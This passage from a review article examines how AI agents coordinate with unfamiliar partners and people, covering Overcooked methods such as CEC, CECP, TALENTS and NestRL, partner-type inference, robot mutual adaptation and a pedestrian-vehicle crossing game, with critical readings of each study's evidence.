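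The scores with real people call for more caution. Both papers report that their method beat HiPT, but the average scores for PASD and IAD are the same after rounding in all five kitchens, even though they reportedly come from different agents and different numbers of participants (19 for PASD and 24 for IAD). Both papers also report an improvement of 22% to 47%, while their own scores imply about 30% to 75%. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the results with simulated partners are the better evidence.

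### When inference fails

An agent with a library of types can be confident and wrong if its partner fits none of them, because its confidence measures only how much better one type fits than the others. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) assumes, for its results on correct beliefs, that the true type is among those the agent considers. If the partner in the worked example actually acts at random, its first two actions match half the time, and the agent then becomes either 97% sure of type A or 87% sure of type B.

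Learned summaries depend on their training partners in a similar way. PACE succeeded 55% of the time with new partners whose preferred recipes it had met in training. When Ma and colleagues trained it with partners who between them preferred only two, four or six of the nine recipes, its success rate with the same test partners fell to 19%, 39% and 49% respectively. If the test partners' preferences were spread evenly, each of these three figures is below the share of partners whose preferred recipe the agent had met in training. The agent may therefore have learned little about serving partners with unfamiliar preferences.

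A partner can also follow a known strategy in an unfamiliar way. LILI learned to block pucks with the edges of its paddle, which worked against a precise robot striker but failed more often when people's shots were imperfect. A version that predicted its opponent without trying to steer them did better, blocking 29 of 40 shots from an expert who followed the robot striker's rule, compared with 18 for the robot without a summary.

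When a partner changes, old evidence becomes misleading. If the agent in the worked example has seen ten A-like actions in a row, it needs eleven B-like actions before it rates B as more likely. Mirsky and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to let beliefs decay towards their starting values. If the agent moves its belief a tenth of the way back to 0.7 before each new observation, three B-like actions are enough. But three slips by an A partner can then mislead it. Another remedy is to train a network to detect a sudden change in how well each type fits.

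PACE averages over all its observations of a partner, so it needs a way to discard them when the partner changes. Ma and colleagues set it to clear its memory when its score dropped well below its best so far. They then replaced its partner halfway through a ten-episode test, without signalling the change. Its success rate was 44%, compared with 55% when the partner stayed the same. That is a modest loss, but a complete replacement is relatively easy to detect. A partner who changes gradually may never cause a large enough drop to trigger a reset, and an unlucky episode with an unchanged partner may clear useful memory.

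Even correct inference is of little use if it comes too late. Suppose the agent in the worked example has to give up a round to watch its partner. In a five-round task, it expects 3.5 successes if it assumes A and 3.2 if it watches first. The two choices are equal over eight rounds, and over twenty rounds the agent expects 14 successes if it assumes A and 15.2 if it watches first.

Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simplified form of poker, where an agent has to risk losing money to see its opponent's card. Agents trained to play 20 hands did best over the first 20. Over 150 hands, they averaged 0.046 chips per hand, compared with 0.053 for agents trained to play 150, which explored more at the start. Designers therefore have to know roughly how long a partnership will last. PECAN relies on past episodes, so a person who plays a single game gets no benefit from its classifier.

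## Experiments in which people play with agents trained for strangers

Unlike most simulated partners, people learn an agent's habits, get out of its way, and sometimes block it on purpose to see what it will do. Researchers have therefore tested Overcooked agents with human players since the first experiments with the game.

### Training with a model of average human play

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues asked whether even a crude model of human play would be a better training partner than a copy of the agent. For each of the five kitchens, they recorded 12 to 17 games between people, split the recordings at random into two sets, and trained a model on each set to predict a person's next move. One model became the agent's training partner, and the other served as the human proxy in tests.

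Each model was a rough average of everyone in its recordings. The models sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues made them act at random after three steps in the same place. The agent also had trouble learning from a competent partner, because it could earn points by letting the model do the cooking. In four of the five kitchens, the agent therefore started training with self-play and moved gradually to the human model.

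The comparison agents had trained by self-play or in a group of three agents that learned together. They scored very well with their training partners but much worse with the human proxy, and the agent trained with the human model outscored them. Carroll and colleagues also tried a planner that searched for nearly optimal moves given a prediction of its partner's behaviour. It did well when it planned with the exact proxy model, but got stuck in loops when it planned with the other model, which came from the same kind of recordings.

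They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better comparison agent in the other two. Its overall advantage over each comparison agent was statistically significant.

The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapted. In Cramped Room, the comparison agents kept to one route to the serving area even when someone was standing in it. People learned to keep out of the way, which the proxy could not learn to do. As in the ten-round game with conventions A and B, a fixed policy can score well if the person adapts to it.

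The result also depends on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 of about 300 games after inspecting the data. Some were incomplete, and in many others people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to find out how it would fail. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), but the advantage over the agents that had learned as a group remained.

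It is also unclear whether the model helped because it resembled people or because its erratic moves took the agent into situations that never came up in self-play. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, but they suggested an experiment in which one agent is trained to work in arbitrary kitchens, which might force self-play to produce more general ways of coordinating.

### Self-play in many kitchens

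Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did much the same thing. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains an agent with a copy of itself but keeps changing the environment. If $V_m(\pi,\pi)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ with its copy in environment $m$, and $p_m$ is how often that environment appears in training, the agent learns the policy that maximises

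$$\sum_{m}p_m\,V_m(\pi,\pi)$$

Training with a population averages over partners in one environment, whereas CEC averages over environments with one partner.

A small game shows why varying the layout during training might help agents play with strangers. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares and earn points while they occupy different ones. If the layout is fixed, self-play may teach the red player to go up and the blue player to go down, while another training run may teach the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change every time, "red goes up" is of little use, but going to the square your partner is not heading for always works.

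Each step deducts 1 point, and each step with the players on different green squares adds 3. An ideal player needs three steps to get there and then gains 2 points per step for the remaining 97, for a total of 191 out of a possible 200, or 0.955. With new partners, CEC agents averaged 0.931 in a layout they had never seen, outscoring self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had trained in it. CEC agents averaged 0.966 in 100 other new layouts, where the agents trained in one layout failed.

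Changing the environment helped less when the game had more solutions. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares and rewarded the players for occupying either the two green squares or the two pink ones. CEC agents averaged only 0.404 with new partners in the fixed layout, still better than the 0.251 for agents trained with a population. The players now also had to agree on a colour, and moving the squares around does not help them do that.

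For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates kitchens. It keeps only the walls of one of the five original kitchens, puts onions, plates, pots and serving areas in random places that the players can reach, and may then rotate the result. The program can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. Jha and colleagues excluded the original five from training.

They compared CEC with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, which was then the leading method for working with strangers in a single kitchen. An E3T agent trains with a copy of itself that makes some of its moves at random, and an extra network learns to predict the partner's actions. CEC agents had the highest average cross-play score in the original kitchens, even though, unlike the other agents, they had never trained there.

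Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero in all 100 new kitchens. These scores are weak evidence of how well the agents handle strangers, because the agents had learned sequences of moves for one kitchen, such as walking to a particular square and interacting with whatever is there, and could not cook in a different kitchen with any partner.

Jha and colleagues also trained copies of a CEC agent further through self-play, each in one of the original kitchens. This extra training was about 3% as long as the first stage, but it substantially improved cross-play in that kitchen. It also made the agents worse in the 100 new kitchens. A designer who knows where an agent will work may accept that loss, but a household robot that specialises in one kitchen may be less useful after its owner moves house.

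### Why people preferred an agent that scored less

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. Participants played 200-step rounds with different agents in random order and answered seven questions after each round. E3T agents had the highest success rate, followed closely by CEC agents, which clearly beat Fictitious Co-Play. However, participants rated the CEC agents best.

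Participants found CEC agents the least frustrating and the most enjoyable. They also rated them highest both for adapting to the player and for acting consistently, so people did not experience these two qualities as opposites. The agents given extra training in the test kitchen also got high ratings, and their average rating was significantly higher than E3T's.

The main reason seems to be that CEC agents got out of people's way. They collided with people less often than any other agent. Stepping aside takes time, and an agent that fits in with a person's inefficient plan will deliver fewer soups than one that pushes ahead with a better plan. E3T agents also had the advantage of training in the test kitchens. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025), which describes the software behind the experiment, suggests that the agents from earlier methods succeeded in less collaborative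 ways.

Scores can hide this sort of difference because one player can often do most of the task. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often one player's action made a useful action by the other possible. They included cases where a person put an onion on the counter and the agent cooked it in a soup that was served, but not cases where the players only passed the onion back and forth.

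Researchers paired several agents designed for strangers with people and with models of human play. Exchanges between partners were consistently rare, and higher-scoring teams did not necessarily have more of them. The agents often failed to respond when a partner tried to start one. But an agent can also suit its partner by staying on the other side of the kitchen, so a low number of exchanges does not prove that it is ignoring the person.

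### Varying the kitchens and the partners

Jha and colleagues tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners by training E3T agents across generated kitchens, but the agents averaged only 28 in cross-play in the original kitchens, compared with 131 for CEC. Randomly acting partners in constantly changing kitchens seem to have made learning too difficult with the same network and amount of training.

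Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found an effective way to combine varied partners and varied environments in training. They first showed why varied environments alone might not be enough. In their foraging game, two players have to reach the same goal, out of two, and stay there. CEC agents coped well with new goal locations when they played with familiar partners, but scored much lower with new partners. When both the partners and the locations were new, CEC agents earned about half as much as agents trained with the new method.

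The two goals are equally good, so the players need a convention for choosing between them. One training run might learn to choose the goal further to the left, and another the goal nearer the top. Moving the goals does not remove these conventions, because they apply wherever the goals are.

CEC agents also form conventions in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues examined what eight of them did when holding an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring. Some preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise route, and others preferred to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one.

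The new method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), uses these differences to create a training population:

1. Train several agents separately by self-play across generated kitchens. Save each one early, midway and late in training, as in Fictitious Co-Play.
2. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with them, changing both the partner and the kitchen.

During the second stage, the agent also learns to predict what the game will look like one step later. A recurrent network compresses what the agent has observed so far into a list of numbers, $z_t$. Another part of the network uses $z_t$ and the agent's own action $a_t$ to predict the next state, $s_{t+1}$. Training maximises the game score minus a multiple of the prediction error

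$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\right]$$

The error for a step is about 0.11 if the network gave the actual next state a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave it a probability of 0.1. When the partner is standing at a pot with an onion, the network has to anticipate whether the partner will drop it in, and know that this would raise the number of onions in the pot. The prediction task therefore pushes the agent to learn about its partner even when doing so earns no immediate points. Without this task, CECP agents scored clearly lower in cross-play.

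Zhang and colleagues tested CECP with 73 people, each assigned to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. After a tutorial, everyone played six 200-step episodes, each with a different kind of agent. Besides CECP, the agents were trained with CEC, PACE (which rewards an agent for identifying its partner), and three methods that train with a population in a single kitchen, including Fictitious Co-Play.

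Teams with CECP agents scored significantly more than teams with any other agent tested, even though CECP agents had never trained in the test kitchens and the single-kitchen agents had. People also rated CECP agents as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. This suggests that an agent can be a pleasant partner without scoring less. But the experiment did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people, so it does not show whether CECP would beat E3T.

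### Evidence that the agent recognises skill

CECP agents seem to retain information about how good their partner is. Zhang and colleagues paired a CECP agent with partners saved at the three stages of training and used a simple classifier to guess the partner's stage from $z_t$. The guesses were better than chance and improved as the episode went on. The same method did not work with the internal state of a CEC agent.

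The evidence from human players is weaker. The classifier's labels loosely matched how much experience of Overcooked the players reported, and those it classed as late-stage partners reported the most on average. The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately in episodes with higher scores.

An agent can hold information about its partner without using it, so Zhang and colleagues also checked whether its actions changed. They recorded 8,000 episodes with partners from each stage and looked for game states that had come up more than ten times with all three. They ignored the first ten steps of each episode, since the agent would have had little time to learn about its partner. For each state, they calculated

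$$I=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{z}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,z)\,\|\,\bar{\pi}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the partner's training stage, $\pi(\cdot\mid s,z)$ gives the agent's action probabilities in state $s$ with partners from that stage, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of those probabilities over the three stages. The result is zero if the agent acts the same way with everyone and about 0.64 if it always takes one action with beginners and another with everyone else.

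The average was higher for every agent in every kitchen than when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the partner labels. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the upper pot already has two onions and the right pot has one. With a skilled partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the right pot, which is closer, presumably because it can rely on the partner to add another. With a beginner, it puts the onion in the upper pot and completes that soup itself.

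This is close to the test of adaptation proposed at the start, in which only the partner changes. An agent with a fixed policy would have the same action probabilities in the same state with any partner, so CECP agents must be using something from earlier in the episode. Their memory may contain an estimate of the partner's skill, but it could instead reflect when or how they reached the state, since an agent playing with a beginner may get there later or by a different route.

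Zhang and colleagues ran this test only with simulated partners, and even there the differences concern skill rather than convention. They note that the agent's internal state captures a partner's broad skill level but not their specific intentions.

### Learning norms from many people

Another way to prepare for strangers is to work out what successful human partners have in common. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, using a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing and can only change their speed. Each starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down, and whoever crosses first earns 50 more. If they collide, the pedestrian ends up with −150 and the vehicle with −100. Unlike in Overcooked, the players have separate scores, so each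 would prefer to go first.

Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 crossings between pairs drawn from 96 people. They sorted these by the players' combined score and identified three norms that distinguished good crossings from bad ones:

- *The outcome becomes clear early.* A network estimated the probabilities of three outcomes: pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision. Uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1.58 bits if all three are equally likely and about 0.57 if one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. It fell quickly in good crossings and stayed high before collisions.
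- *One player presses on and the other gives way.* From both players' progress and speed, Yang and colleagues calculated an angle for each player, from 0° for complete self-interest to 90° for complete deference. In good crossings, the two angles soon added up to about 90°.
- *The player with the advantage goes first.* This could be the one who started closer or faster. When neither had a head start, the vehicle crossed first more often, perhaps because a collision would cost it less.

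Yang and colleagues wrote these norms into the instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, telling it, for example, to speed up if both players were holding back and to slow down if both were rushing. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small network to imitate its decisions. They made three other networks in the same way, using different instructions. The first set contained only the rules of the game. The second also told the model to predict the other player's movements before acting, and the third added instead that it should give more weight to avoiding collisions than to crossing first.

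In the live test, 24 new people each played 72 crossings, 18 with each of the four agents. They believed the arrangement was the same as in the earlier experiment, in which most opponents were human. The combined score of person and agent was highest with the agent that had the norms. It was nearly four times the score with the rules-only agent, 51% higher than with the agent that predicted first, and 12% higher than with the cautious agent. It was also 43% higher than the score of the human pairs in the earlier experiment.

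The 12% is the most informative figure, because the rules-only agent was a weak baseline and the human pairs were different people tested separately. Compared with the agent that predicted first, the norms raised the agent's own score by only 9%, so most of the 51% improvement went to the people. In this game, general rules about taking turns helped human partners more than an instruction to think about what this particular player would do next.

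In simulated games, networks trained to imitate the recorded players scored lower than the agent given explicit norms. A network trained only on the best crossings did worse than those also trained on mediocre ones, probably because its training data had no examples of players recovering from a bad start. The norm about advantage was especially useful when agents played copies of themselves, because it gave two otherwise identical players a basis for taking different roles.

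### Do these agents ignore the individual?

The agents in these experiments differ in how much of a person's behaviour they could have used:

| Experiment | People | Play with each agent | Record the agent could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carroll and colleagues** | 60 | Five games of 400 steps | None beyond the current state |
| **Jha and colleagues (CEC)** | 80 | A new agent every 200-step round | The current round |
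| **Zhang and colleagues (CECP)** | 73 | One episode of 200 steps | The current episode |
| **Yang and colleagues** | 24 | 18 crossings of roughly 6 seconds | The last second |

Carroll and colleagues' agent is designed to treat everyone alike. Yang and colleagues' agent can respond to someone who has just sped up, but it has no memory of the same person rushing through the previous crossing. CEC and CECP agents have memory that lasts one episode, so they could adapt to an individual within that episode.

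Nobody has shown that CEC agents do so. In the game with green squares, agents without a memory never achieved a positive score, so memory matters for learning, but this does not show what a trained agent remembers. In Counter Circuit, self-play agents tended to follow one route and use one pot, while CEC agents moved around more and used both. An agent that flexible could step out of someone's way by reacting only to where the person is standing now.

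Zhang and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that "the agent adapted to me when making decisions", a statement they took from Jha and colleagues' survey. Someone whose partner has just moved aside may well agree, even if the agent would have moved aside for anyone, so high ratings do not show that the agent adapted to that person in particular.

People's answers to the seven questions in Jha and colleagues' survey were also closely related. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, was about 0.87, where 1 would mean that the answers always moved together. Jha and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign that the survey is reliable, but it also means that a high rating for adaptation may partly reflect a general liking for the agent.

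The short sessions make adaptation hard to detect and leave it little time to improve play. Kang and colleagues also used 60-second episodes when they tested state blocking with 40 people. By contrast, the human pairs in McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment improved steadily over 20 episodes together. In a single short episode, an agent has to rely mostly on what it has learned about people in general, so these experiments favour agents that do this well. They cannot show whether the same agents would still be the best partners after an hour.

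A more direct test would be to interrupt a CECP agent halfway through an episode and replace its memory with one from an episode with somebody else, while keeping the kitchen and the person the same. If the team then did worse than after an interruption that left the memory alone, the agent must have been using something it had learned earlier in the episode. Comparing memories from similar and dissimilar players would show how much of what it had learned was about the person.

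## Experiments in which agents change as they work with a person

A team's scores may rise over several rounds because the agent has learned about the person, the person has learned about the agent, or the person has become better at the task. An experimenter can measure how much the agent's learning contributes by testing the same agent with and without access to its partner's history. Few experiments with people do this. Most compare agents that differ in several ways at once, so interpreting their results requires knowing exactly how the agents differ.

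### Robots that lead, follow or do both

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studied tasks in which a robot has a better strategy than the one the person prefers. For example, if a person and a robot are carrying a table and the person starts moving it in the worse of two opposite directions, the robot can go along with them or try to guide them the other way. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of such experiments, lists 69 participants for a 2016 version of the table-carrying study.

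The robot needs some idea of how the person will react. Nikolaidis and colleagues' Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model assumes that people remember only the last few steps and use them to judge what the robot is trying to do. If the robot's strategy differs from theirs, they switch to it with some probability. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis (2017) calls this probability the person's *adaptability*. The short memory keeps planning manageable because the robot has to track only the last few steps and its estimate of the person's adaptability.

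At first, the robot treats every level of adaptability as equally likely. If it insists on its own direction and the person refuses $n$ times in a row, its estimate of the chance that they will switch next time falls to

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

Suppose the robot's direction would save 10 seconds, and each attempt to insist on it takes 3 seconds. The first attempt has a 1/2 chance of working, so it saves 5 seconds on average. The second saves 3.3 seconds on average, still slightly more than it takes. The third would save only 2.5, so the robot should give in after two refusals.

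This robot both leads and follows. It behaves differently from one that does only one or the other:

| | With a person who is willing to switch | With a person who won't switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot that only leads** | They take the better direction after a short dispute | They get stuck |
| **Robot that only follows** | They take the worse direction | They take the worse direction |
| **Robot that does both** | They usually take the better direction after a short dispute | They take the worse direction after a short dispute |

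According to a 2017 overview of this work, teams did significantly better with a robot that both guided and followed its human partner than with one that only followed, and people trusted the two robots about equally. This held for carrying objects, moving around each other, and sharing control of a robot arm.

The advantage depends on the robot being right, and the experimenters ensured that it was. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), participants used a joystick to help a robot arm clear two bottles off a table. They first said which bottle they wanted the robot to take, and the experimenters then made the other bottle the better choice. A robot that followed the person was therefore bound to do worse. If the person had known something the robot didn't, such as which bottle was cracked, following the person would have been better.

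The robot that only follows also responds to what the person does. The comparison therefore measures the value of predicting how people will react to being led. It does not show how much either robot gains from remembering the person's behaviour. The model also assumes that people who adapt copy the robot's strategy. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) dropped this assumption and let the robot decide when to reveal what it can do.

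### Choosing a response from a library

*Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing people with and without an agent that uses their history. It used a game in which two spaceships attack a fortress. One player, the bait, draws the fortress's fire. The fortress has to open its shield to shoot, which gives the other player, the shooter, a chance to destroy it. Teams had one minute to score by destroying the fortress as often as possible.

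Li and colleagues built a library of 13 bait agents and 11 shooter agents, and recorded how well they scored in different pairings. When a person played the shooter, the adaptive agent looked for the shooter in its library that was most like them. It measured similarity by the average log-probability that each library policy $\pi_A$ gave to the person's recent actions:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_A(a_t\mid s_t)$$

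A policy that gave every action a probability of 0.5 would score −0.69, and one that gave every action 0.1 would score −2.3, so the first would be the better match. For the next trial, the agent switched to the bait that had performed best with the matching shooter.

Li and colleagues randomly divided 134 people into three groups. The first played 15 trials with the adaptive agent. The second played every trial with the same agent, chosen at random from the library. The third played each trial with a new, randomly chosen agent, which gave them little chance to learn how it played. After exclusions, the analysis covered 42 people who played the shooter and 29 who played the bait, and it left out the first five trials as training.

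For shooters, teams with the adaptive agent scored 42% more than teams whose partner kept changing. They did not score significantly more than teams with an unchanging partner over the whole test (p = 0.12), although they were ahead in trials 6 to 8. People who kept the same partner then caught up by adapting to it. For baits, the three groups did not differ significantly. The adaptive agent classed most baits as the same type and chose the same response 90% of the time, so it hardly adapted.

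The fixed partner was also a weak baseline, because Li and colleagues chose it at random instead of choosing the agent that worked best with most people. They report scores for seven of the baits with seven of the shooters. A bait chosen at random from this table averages 4.9 kills per minute, and the best single bait averages 5.9. Choosing the best bait for each shooter would raise the average only to 6.0. If people were spread across types as these shooters are, nearly all of the possible improvement would come from choosing one good bait for everyone.

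### Learning the partner types

Hand-built libraries may miss the ways people actually play. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that learns its partner types from recorded games between other agents. It prepares for a stranger in three steps:

1. As in GAMMA, one neural network summarises a stretch of a player's game as a short list of numbers, and a second uses that list to predict the player's next few actions.
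2. A clustering algorithm groups similar lists together. Each group becomes a partner type, and the algorithm also chooses how many types there should be.
3. The second network plays the part of a partner from a randomly chosen type while the main agent trains with it. The agent knows the type and learns which actions it should favour or avoid with that type.

When TALENTS meets a stranger, it has to work out their type. It gives each of the $K$ types an equal weight and lets each type predict the partner's next action. If type $c$ gave the action that the partner actually took a probability of $p_c$, its loss is $\ell_c=-\log p_c$. The *fixed-share* algorithm then updates the weights in two stages:

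$$\tilde w_c=\frac{w_c\,e^{-\eta\ell_c}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta\ell_j}},\qquad w_c^{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The first stage gives more weight to types that predicted well, and $\eta$ controls how much more. The second redistributes a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight equally among all types, so that no type's weight ever falls to zero. TALENTS uses its response to the type with the most weight.

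The sharing helps an agent adapt faster when a partner changes strategy. After ten A-like actions, the agent in the earlier worked example needed eleven B-like ones to switch to B. An agent using fixed share with $\eta=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$ needs only two, but it will also switch wrongly if an A partner slips twice in a row.

Fixed share comes with a mathematical guarantee. Over $T$ steps, if the partner's behaviour divides into $m$ periods and a different one of the types may fit each period best, the extra loss compared with knowing the best type for every period is at most of the order of

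$$\sqrt{T\left(m\ln K+m\ln\frac{T}{m}\right)}$$

This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average extra loss per step shrinks as the game goes on. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners* concludes that TALENTS does no worse with an unfamiliar partner than the best response to the most similar known type. That seems too strong, because the loss measures errors in predicting the partner, not points lost in the game. Like external regret, the loss also doesn't account for how the partner would have reacted to different actions.

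In simulations where the partner was replaced halfway through the game, a version of TALENTS without weight sharing failed to recognise the new partner, and its score suffered in the second half. This shows that discounting old history helps, at least with simulated partners.

The researchers then recruited 119 people for a version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. Each person played in one of three kitchens and spent four minutes with each of three agents: TALENTS, GAMMA, and an agent trained as the best response to the whole population. The researchers slowed the agents to human speed.

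TALENTS teams scored significantly more than teams with either of the other agents. People also rated TALENTS higher than the best-response agent for trust and how smoothly the team worked. Judging by the reported statistics, the score analysis seems to have covered about 86 people and the ratings analysis about 64, after the researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks.

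The three agents differ in how they were trained as well as in how they use the partner's behaviour, so the study does not show how much identifying the person's type contributed to the results. Comparing TALENTS with a version that was given a random type would have tested this more directly. The tests of PECAN used random skill labels in a similar way.

### Training with partners that adapt

The simulated partners that TALENTS trains with each keep to one strategy for the whole episode. Biswas and colleagues argue that this leaves an agent unprepared for people, who change in response to it. Their method, NestRL, has three levels:

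- *Level 0* consists of hand-written programs, each of which always makes the same recipe.
- *Level 1* agents train with the Level 0 programs, so they learn to adapt to whichever recipe their partner is making.
- *Level 2*, the NestRL agent itself, trains with Level 1 agents whose networks are frozen. These partners still adapt during play, because they respond to what they have observed, but the way they adapt doesn't change.

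This resembles one of Loftin and Oliehoek's proposals for getting round their impossibility theorem, in which partners differ in how deeply they reason.

The tests used the three-recipe kitchen described earlier, in rounds of five episodes. When the older methods trained only with Level 0 programs, they succeeded about 95% of the time with those static partners. With new Level 1 partners, their success fell to between 35% and 56%. Biswas and colleagues then trained every method with adaptive partners instead and tested it again:

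| Method | Success after training with static partners | Success after training with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| **PACE** | 56% | 83% |
| **Recurrent network with no special training about partners** | 53% | 87% |
| **LIAM** | 50% | 70% |
| **LIAM with memory across episodes** | 35% | 92% |
| **LILI** | 44% | 68% |
| **NestRL's network** | 63% | 82% |

All the success rates are with new adaptive partners. Each row compares networks of the same kind, tested with the same partners, so this is good evidence that practising with adaptive partners helps. However, the comparison favours the second column, because the test partners had learned to adapt in the same way as the training partners. The rows are harder to compare with each other because each method had its own test partners.

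Memory across episodes makes LIAM perform worse if it has trained with static partners, but much better if it has trained with adaptive ones. LIAM may have learned from static partners that a partner's last recipe predicts the next one. This is true of static partners, but if an adaptive partner makes the same assumption about LIAM, each can keep switching to the recipe the other has just left.

More time together did not solve the problem either. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which Biswas and colleagues extended each round from five episodes to 25. PACE's average success rate rose only from 55% to 61%, while NestRL's rose from 90% to 93.5%.

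### What the theorem guarantees

Biswas and colleagues also proved that nested training does not produce what they call *signalling conventions*. These are solutions that depend on an arbitrary code unrelated to the task, and that fail with anyone who follows a different solution. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The Level 0 programs do not use signalling conventions.
- Training finds the policy with the highest average score over at least two partners, and some single policy works as well with each partner as a policy designed for that partner alone.
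- The partners at one level stay frozen while the next level trains.

Let $V_j(\pi)$ be the score of policy $\pi$ with partner $j$, and $V_j^*$ the best possible score with that partner. For $k$ partners,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}V_j(\pi)\leq\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}V_j^*$$

The two sides are equal only if $\pi$ is a best response to every partner. Such a policy exists by the second assumption, so training finds one. It succeeds with partners that have no signalling convention, which a policy based on one could not do. The same argument then applies to the next level.

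The argument depends mainly on the second assumption, which fails whenever an agent loses reward by finding out about its partner. In the ten-round game with conventions A and B, suppose one partner always plays A and another always plays B. An agent designed for one of these partners would score 10 with that partner. But a single agent for both has to make its first choice before it has seen its partner play, so it can score at most 10 with one and 9 with the other. In the kitchen, an agent can watch its partner before choosing a recipe, but it loses some reward in training by waiting, so the assumption is at best approximately true.

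The theorem also rules out only private conventions that fail with everybody else. An agent could still have a habit that causes trouble with half of the people it meets.

The experiments suggest the benefit is real even though the assumptions are too strict. Agents that learned alongside their partners succeeded 100% of the time with those partners but only 19% of the time with new ones. For the six methods that trained with frozen adaptive partners, the success rate fell by 5 to 28 percentage points.

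### Why the agent takes the lead

A Level 0 program always makes its own recipe, so a Level 1 agent does best by waiting to see which recipe that is. In 85.5% of episodes, Level 1 agents committed to a recipe after their partner did. Two agents that both do this may each wait for the other until time runs out.

NestRL trains with partners that wait, so it learns to go first. It committed to a recipe before its partner in about 80% of the episodes in which the pair put food on the plate. Methods trained with static partners went first only 23% to 46% of the time. In 84% of the episodes where NestRL led, the first ingredient its partner picked up belonged to the same recipe. *Becoming Team Members*, a 2021 study of people and robots learning to work together, had described similar patterns of waiting and taking the initiative.

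An agent that leads does not need to know anything about its partner. If every partner is willing to follow, the agent can do well by choosing the same recipe every time. Biswas and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-6.1, which had never trained with these partners. It succeeded 89% of the time, slightly more often than NestRL, probably because it chose a recipe and let its partner follow.

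Leading a partner does not work if the partner can't follow. In a larger kitchen with six recipes, each partner could make only two of them, and the agent had to find out which two. GPT-6.1 succeeded 33% of the time overall, improving from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth. NestRL succeeded 77% of the time. It had learned to hold up an ingredient and watch how its partner reacted. A partner that could use the ingredient typically fetched a matching one within 12 steps, while a partner that couldn't use it typically took 29 steps to fetch its first useful ingredient.

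When NestRL picked up the wrong kind of ingredient, it switched to the right kind 61% of the time. It then succeeded in 21% of episodes, and it never succeeded if it didn't switch. This is much better evidence of adaptation than its results in the smaller kitchen, because the agent has to use what its partner does. However, the other methods had trained only with static partners in this test, so their success rates of 28% to 41% do not show how well they could have learned to adapt.

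### NestRL with people

Biswas and colleagues then compared NestRL with PACE in the three-recipe kitchen. Each of 25 people played two rounds of five episodes with each agent, in an order that varied between people. Each episode lasted 40 seconds, and people earned a bonus for each round in which the team delivered all five dishes.

Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Over the five episodes of a round, the delivery rate rose with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE, a significant difference in trend (p = 0.008). People also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.4 versus 2.6 on a seven-point scale).

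Both agents can use earlier episodes of the round, so the study does not compare an agent with and without its partner's history. The main difference between the agents is that only NestRL had trained with adaptive partners. Another difference is that PACE was also rewarded during training for identifying its partner. Testing people with the version of PACE that had trained with adaptive partners would have separated the effects of these two differences.

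The delivery rate may also rise because the people are learning. NestRL tends to choose a recipe early, and someone who notices this can do better each time by following. PACE is more likely to wait, which gives people less to learn from. Before the main test, participants practised for two rounds with rule-based partners, and the instructions warned them that a partner might prefer particular recipes. If the practice partners always made the same recipe, as the Level 0 programs do, people would have learned to wait and follow, which suits an agent that leads. Clearing NestRL's memory between episodes would show how much of the improvement depends on what the agent remembers.

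### Removing the prediction of the partner

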